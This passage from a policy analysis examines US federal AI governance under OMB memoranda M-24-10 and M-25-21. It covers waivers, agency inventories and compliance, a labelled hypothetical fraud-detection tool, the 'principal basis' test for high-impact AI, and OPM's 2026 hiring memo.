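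Commenters on the draft thought officers had too much discretion to waive the practices. They proposed time limits, periodic reviews, publication, or no waivers at all. The nine groups wanted a strong presumption against waivers and a core of practices that no officer could waive. OMB responded by adding the annual certification and the published summaries. It did not set an expiry date for waivers or require its own approval of them.

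The Brennan Center (2024), a law and policy institute, welcomed the safeguards but objected that waivers and determinations face no external review, and wanted OMB to examine and challenge them. The ACLU, a civil liberties organization, said exceptions and waivers for national security and law enforcement significantly undercut the protections. These criticisms seem fair, because the officer who granted a waiver is also the one who confirms each year that it was right, and a police or immigration agency can describe much of its work as critical operations. Publication helps, but an agency may withhold details where law or policy requires it.

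### An invented example: a tool that flags fraud

In a hypothetical case, a benefits agency plans to use a vendor's tool that scores claims for signs of fraud. A high score suspends payment until an employee reviews the claim. The agency tests the tool on 20,000 claimants it knows to be honest, 10,000 from each of two racial groups. The tool wrongly flags 2 percent of the first group (200 people) and 5 percent of the second (500 people).

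Detecting fraud in government services is on the list of uses presumed to affect rights. A determination that this system does not affect rights would be hard to justify because its score alone suspends the payment. It would be easier to justify if a flag only sent the file to an investigator, who needed independent evidence to suspend the payment.

In its impact assessment, the agency might measure the benefit as money saved, and would have to weigh this against the harm to honest people who lose income while they wait. As part of the assessment, it must also examine the training data. If past investigators examined the second group more closely, their records would show more fraud in that group, and the tool could learn to repeat the pattern.

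The agency finds the 700 wrongful flags through the real-world test. It has to compare the groups because the overall error rate of 3.5 percent doesn't show the gap between them. It must then decide whether the disparity is "significant", and the memorandum sets no numerical limit. The agency could report that the tool correctly clears 98 percent of honest claimants in one group and 95 percent in the other, or that it wrongly flags the second group two and a half times as often. Both descriptions are accurate, but the first makes the problem look much smaller.

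If the agency accepts that the gap is significant, it could require a higher score before suspending payment or have an employee check each flag first. If a gap remains, the agency must stop using the tool for decisions only if it can't adequately mitigate the risk of unlawful discrimination, which its lawyers would have to determine.

RegLab wanted agencies to compare such gaps with those under existing practice. If employees working without the tool had wrongly flagged 300 people in the first group and 800 in the second, the tool would reduce wrongful flags in both groups and narrow the gap. The final memorandum does not adopt RegLab's proposed wording, but its duty to mitigate covers disparities that decrease equity "as a result of the government's use of the AI", which arguably allows the comparison.

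An office that did not help develop the tool then reviews the assessment and the trial. The agency does not have to consult the people it suspects, but it should consider consulting civil society groups or outside experts. Before launch, the agency describes the tool in its inventory and trains the employees who will review flags.

Once the tool is running, the agency must notify people whose claims it treats as fraudulent because of the tool, though it may delay notice during an active law enforcement investigation. These people can use the existing appeals process. The agency doesn't have to let claimants opt out if it uses the tool solely for fraud, but it would lose this exemption if it also used the scores to set benefit amounts. An honest claimant in the second group therefore can't avoid the higher risk of a wrongful flag, and can only contest the flag afterwards.

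The agency must keep monitoring both groups and repeat the real-world test at least once a year. If the error rate for the second group rose to 8 percent, the agency would have to investigate and mitigate any discrimination, or safely stop using the tool if it could not.

If the agency had already been using the tool in 2024 and the vendor was slow to supply information, the agency could have asked OMB for an extension. Its Chief AI Officer might also waive individual notices, arguing that they would alert organized fraudsters and impede critical operations. Some commenters feared that such a waiver could override notice requirements in other laws. OMB replied that the practices supplement existing law, so the agency would still have to send any notice required by due process or a benefits statute.

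## How agencies applied the rules, and what replaced them

In 2024 most large agencies named the officials and published the plans that M-24-10 required. They were much less ready to apply the minimum practices by December 1, and OMB granted extensions for 206 uses of AI. Before the longest extensions expired, a new administration replaced the memorandum and set a later deadline.

### Officers and compliance plans

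Wang and colleagues searched public sources on 266 agencies up to October 20, 2024. All 24 CFO Act agencies had publicly named a Chief AI Officer, as had nine of the 11 other agencies with at least 1,000 employees. Overall, only 80 of the 266 had named one, but many of the rest are bureaus inside a department, and it was unclear whether each bureau needed its own officer. Nearly all the officers already worked in government, except at the Justice Department, which chose a professor of computer science.

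By the same date, 42 agencies had published compliance plans and 13 had published statements that they did not plan to use AI. Every CFO Act agency published a plan, though five were late. By contrast, only five of 40 agencies published the plans called for by M-21-06, OMB's 2020 memorandum on regulating companies' AI.

Many of the new plans contained little detail. Of the 42 agencies, 37 mentioned an internal body to govern AI, but only 14 explained how it would achieve its aims. Twenty-five had guidance for staff on generative AI, and nine explained how their safeguards for it worked. The Commerce Department described AI governance as "broadly unfunded". About two-thirds of agencies had not specifically requested money for AI in their fiscal 2025 budgets, but they prepared those budgets around the time M-24-10 came out and may not have known what complying would cost.

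Writing for EPIC, Tobin-Miyaji (2024) reviewed 31 compliance plans in *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans* and found that some did little more than repeat the memorandum. Asked to describe barriers to responsible use of AI, the Securities and Exchange Commission said it would set up a working group to identify them. The Social Security Administration did not mention Insight, a tool that checks disability decisions for possible errors, although a fifth of the staff surveyed about it had reported problems with its accuracy. Tobin-Miyaji inferred that the agency either did not consider Insight rights-impacting or was obscuring it. That inference is too strong, because M-24-10 required agencies to list their AI uses in their inventories, not in their plans. In its next inventory, the agency classified nine of its 23 uses as affecting rights or safety.

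### The 2024 inventory and the extensions

The inventories were due on December 16, 2024, two weeks after the deadline for the minimum practices. The *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*, a page from the council of agencies' chief information officers (CIO Council), puts the total that day at more than 1,700 uses, including 227 that affected rights or safety. By January 23, 2025, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* listed 2,133 uses from 41 agencies, including 351 that affected rights or safety.

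The second figure rose by 124, exactly the number Justice reported. *AI in Action* (Martorana, 2025), the federal chief information officer's summary of the earlier data, does not list Justice among the four agencies with the most uses, though its 240 uses would have put it second. Justice was therefore probably missing from the December count.

Veterans Affairs reported 145 of the 351 uses, so it and Justice together accounted for 77 percent of them. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) put only four of its 271 uses in either category, and Interior put none of its 180. Agencies do different work, but gaps this large suggest that they also interpreted the definitions differently.

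The 206 extensions equal about 90% of the 227 uses in the December count. The true share may be lower, because OMB may have granted some extensions for uses that agencies reported later or withheld from the public. Even so, the deadline forced few agencies to choose between complying and switching a system off. According to the CIO Council, OMB considered each agency's reasons for requesting an extension, its plans for limiting the risks, and whether a shutdown could interrupt critical government processes. The last factor is sensible, but it favors the systems that an agency already depends on most.

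Many of these systems probably met some of the requirements. Martorana reported that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80 percent of the uses affecting rights or safety, and independent evaluations for more than 70 percent. A smaller share of rights-impacting uses, nearly half, had a process for individuals to appeal an outcome or opt out of the AI.

### The change of administration

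President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, but M-24-10 stayed in force because it was also based on the two AI statutes. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179. The order directed OMB to revise M-24-10 to fit a policy of sustaining and enhancing "America's global AI dominance", according to *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump.

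This left agencies preparing documents under rules they knew would change. The large agencies' AI strategies were due on March 28. That month, the Federation of American Scientists' *A Call to Uphold OMB Guidance on Federal Agency Use Case Inventories* (2025) urged the government to keep the 2024 reporting rules and give agencies the resources to follow them. On April 3, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21 and gave the large agencies until September 30 to publish strategies under the new rules.

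The administration mainly argued that bureaucracy had slowed the government down. In a statement from the White House (2025), Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for a widening gap in AI adoption. It is hard to attribute much of this gap to M-24-10, since agencies' reported uses of AI more than doubled in 2024, although better reporting may explain part of the increase.

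### What M-25-21 kept and dropped

OMB's M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), keeps most of the structure of M-24-10. Agencies still need a Chief AI Officer, CFO Act agencies still need a board, and agencies must still stop using risky AI that does not comply. Like M-24-10, the new memorandum covers the independent regulators because it is based on the statutes.

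| Provision | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI Officer's minimum grade outside CFO Act agencies | GS-15 | GS-14 |
| AI as "a primary role" of the officer at CFO Act agencies | Required | Not mentioned |
| Board meetings | At least two a year | No minimum |
| AI subject to safeguards | Rights-impacting or safety-impacting | High-impact |
| When the agency must presume a listed use is covered | AI controls or significantly influences the outcome | AI is a principal basis for a decision or action |
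| Who may determine that a listed use is not covered | Chief AI Officer only | An appropriate official, who notifies the Chief AI Officer |
| Pilot programs | No general exemption | Exempt if limited in scale and duration and certified by the Chief AI Officer |
| Extra time from OMB | Up to one year | None |

An agency had 60 days to "retain or designate" a Chief AI Officer. Civil rights and privacy officials keep their seats on the boards, but OMB removed the equity seat. Officials for procurement, personnel and several other areas need to take part only when relevant.

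High-impact AI combines the two earlier categories. It is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights, access to services, health and safety, infrastructure or strategic assets. OMB also condensed the 28 presumed uses into 15 broader categories. It no longer names detecting emotions or copying a person's voice without consent.

M-25-21 made an easily overlooked change to the presumption. It applies the "principal basis" test to the list as well as to the definition, whereas M-24-10 used a broader test for the list. An official who thinks the AI is only one input to a decision can therefore argue that the presumption never applied.

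M-25-21 replaces the 15 minimum practices with seven, which apply to all high-impact AI:

1. Test the AI before deployment.
2. Complete an impact assessment.
3. Monitor performance and adverse effects.
4. Train the operators.
5. Provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate.

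The change is less than the smaller number of practices suggests, because OMB combined some of them. Independent review, for example, is now part of the impact assessment. The assessment is also stricter in one way, since the official who accepts the risk must sign it.

The larger losses are in protection for individuals. Agencies no longer have to notify people of an adverse decision that results from AI. They have to offer an opt-out only in pilots, and only when possible. M-25-21 also drops the specific duty to test whether AI performs significantly worse for some groups, and the duty to mitigate disparities that decrease equity. Agencies must still plan for and monitor possible breaches of civil rights law. In the hypothetical fraud tool example, the agency could report only the overall error rate before launch and miss the gap between the two groups.

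Critics have seen some continuity between M-25-21 and the earlier guidance. The Federation of American Scientists found that the new memo includes similar elements but uses a more flexible model driven by the agencies. Quinn Anex-Ries, an analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told FedScoop that it had kept many of the risk practices, which he took as a sign of wide support for them. He also thought agencies had little excuse for being unprepared, because they had been working on similar rules since March 2024.

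### The deadline of April 3, 2026

M-25-21 gave agencies 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to apply the new practices or stop using the AI. The original deadline under M-24-10 was December 1, 2024, and a full extension would have moved it to December 1, 2025. OMB rescinded M-24-10 before any full extension ended, so a system with an extension could run for 16 months past the original deadline without all of the safeguards.

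OMB relied largely on the inventories to check compliance. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* told agencies to update them as appropriate for the April deadline and to publish a summary of every waiver by then. Agencies had to complete nine fields on risk management for each fully deployed high-impact use. Seven are multiple-choice questions, such as whether the agency has tested the AI or has an appeals process. The answers show what an agency reports about its safeguards, but not how well those safeguards work.

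Reporters contacted 28 agencies for FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The results varied widely:

- Veterans Affairs completed the nine fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four other uses or moved them back to pre-deployment, which exempted them from the compliance requirements.
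- Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the standards. It listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information.
- NASA said its only high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was incomplete and the monitoring rules were unfinished.
- State retired one high-impact use that had been in a pilot. It gave no information about an appeals process for its other two.
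- Energy reclassified two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as not high-impact.
- The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reclassified a records management system. Its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements.
- Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation, Commerce and HHS had posted no updated inventory and did not respond.

Reclassifying a system may correct a mistake rather than evade the rules. Energy's first label for Copilot may have been wrong, because a general office assistant is rarely a principal basis for a decision about someone's rights. But agencies had an incentive to find such mistakes just before the deadline, because a new label removed the need for safeguards.

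Few agencies used waivers. The Department of Energy waived independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though it had classified the tool as not high-impact and so did not need a waiver. An agency that can reclassify a system as not high-impact has little reason to use a waiver, which it would have to justify and report.

Homeland Security's silence mattered more because its agents use an AI app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and check their identity against a biometric database. A partial government shutdown had limited the department's operations for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution rejected this as an excuse because the department had known about the deadline for a year.

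In February 2026, GAO found that the January version of the department's AI inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). The article added that the entries gave little detail about how immigration enforcement tools performed. The department updated its inventory after the April deadline. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argued in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department and its immigration enforcement agency had still not met even the administration's minimal transparency standards. GAO's finding does not refute their argument, because it came before the deadline and concerned whether the inventory contained the required information, which is a lower standard than whether the public can judge the risks.

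The same month, Wilkinson (2026) reported in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that a new directive lets the department's Chief AI Officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses. M-25-21 allows waivers only of the minimum practices, one application at a time and on specified grounds. The directive can't relax OMB's rules, but one official can now waive the department's own bans.

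A published plan guaranteed little, as the Small Business Administration shows. Its 2024 plan, like those of the other 23 CFO Act agencies, referred to a governance body. Two years later, the agency's inspector general concluded that it needed an AI governance board and better classification of high-impact uses, as Bracken (2026) reported in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*. In April, the agency had been among those that identified no high-impact uses.

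### The 2025 inventory and "principal basis"

OMB published the combined 2025 inventory on April 14, 2026, with 3,611 uses. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reported a rise of 105 percent from an early 2024 count of 1,757. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* gave 69 percent, which is the better comparison because it starts from the later total of 2,133. Even the 69 percent figure overstates the growth in use. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425 mainly because the agency began reporting research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA, the increase is about 51 percent.

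High-impact uses made up 12 percent of the inventory, compared with about 16 percent for rights-impacting and safety-impacting uses a year earlier. The number of uses in these categories still rose, from 351 to roughly 430. Agencies also listed 110 uses they had presumed high-impact but then determined were not, about one for every four they classified as high-impact.

Valerie Wirtschafter, who analyzed the inventory for Brookings, told FedScoop that many agencies justified these determinations by saying the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. She called the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, said it can be very hard to tell whether AI is a principal basis when a person uses its output to decide. She thought it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That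 test would be clearer, but it could cover many trivial uses, a problem Stanford RegLab raised about the 2023 draft.

### Hiring and the August 2026 memo

On August 27, 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) applied the test for high-impact AI to federal hiring. Its memo advises agencies that four kinds of AI tools are generally not high-impact: those for writing job announcements, evaluating applicants, reviewing files before an offer, and assessing hiring data (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*). OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, said the memo was meant to help "overly cautious" agencies that treated any use of AI in hiring as high-impact.

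M-25-21 lists hiring and pre-employment screening among the uses presumed to be high-impact, and says a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. Because human oversight alone does not exempt a tool, OPM argued that AI is generally not a principal basis for a decision when an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result. In that case, OPM says, the official's "independent review, evaluation, and adoption supply the decision's own justification".

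Anex-Ries welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to the conclusion about evaluating applicants. He said a tool could assess candidates, summarize their files and recommend whom to hire, and so greatly affect the decision, without being subject to any of the minimum practices. He added that a high-impact label only requires safeguards and does not forbid the tool. OPM makes the same point in its memo, which weakens the case for avoiding the label.

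OPM's reasoning works best for applicants whose files an official reads. Suppose 400 people apply for a job, an AI tool ranks them, and an official carefully reviews the top 20. The official may have independent reasons for choosing among those 20, but the other 380 lost their chance because of the ranking. By OPM's test, the tool should count as high-impact for them, because nobody independently reviewed their files. An agency that relied on the memo's general conclusion could easily miss this.

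The test also assumes that agencies have enough staff for a real review. In October 2026 an Agriculture Department technology official called keeping a person involved in AI decisions "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). If reviewers only have time to approve what the software recommends, the reason for the exemption no longer applies.

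### When OMB must next update the guidance

The Act requires OMB to update the memorandum every two years but does not address replacement. OMB replaced the memorandum in April 2025, so the next deadline depends on how one interprets the requirement.

If M-25-21 counts as the first update to M-24-10, it came almost a year before the due date of March 28, 2026. The next update would then be due on April 3, 2027 if the two years run from the actual update, or on March 28, 2028 if the original schedule stays fixed. If M-25-21 is instead a new memorandum under the Act, its first update is due on April 3, 2027. The text gives some support to this reading, because OMB states that M-25-21 "rescinds and replaces" M-24-10 and that the Act required the new memorandum. April 3, 2027 is the safer date for OMB to plan around because it meets the deadline under all three readings.

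OPM was still applying M-25-21 in August 2026, so OMB had evidently not replaced it by then. The reporting instructions for the 2025 inventory explain how to report under M-25-21 but don't change it. Agencies' next compliance plans are due by September 30, 2027, two years after the last ones. If OMB issued an update on April 3, 2027, the deadline would stay the same, because agencies would have 180 days to respond.
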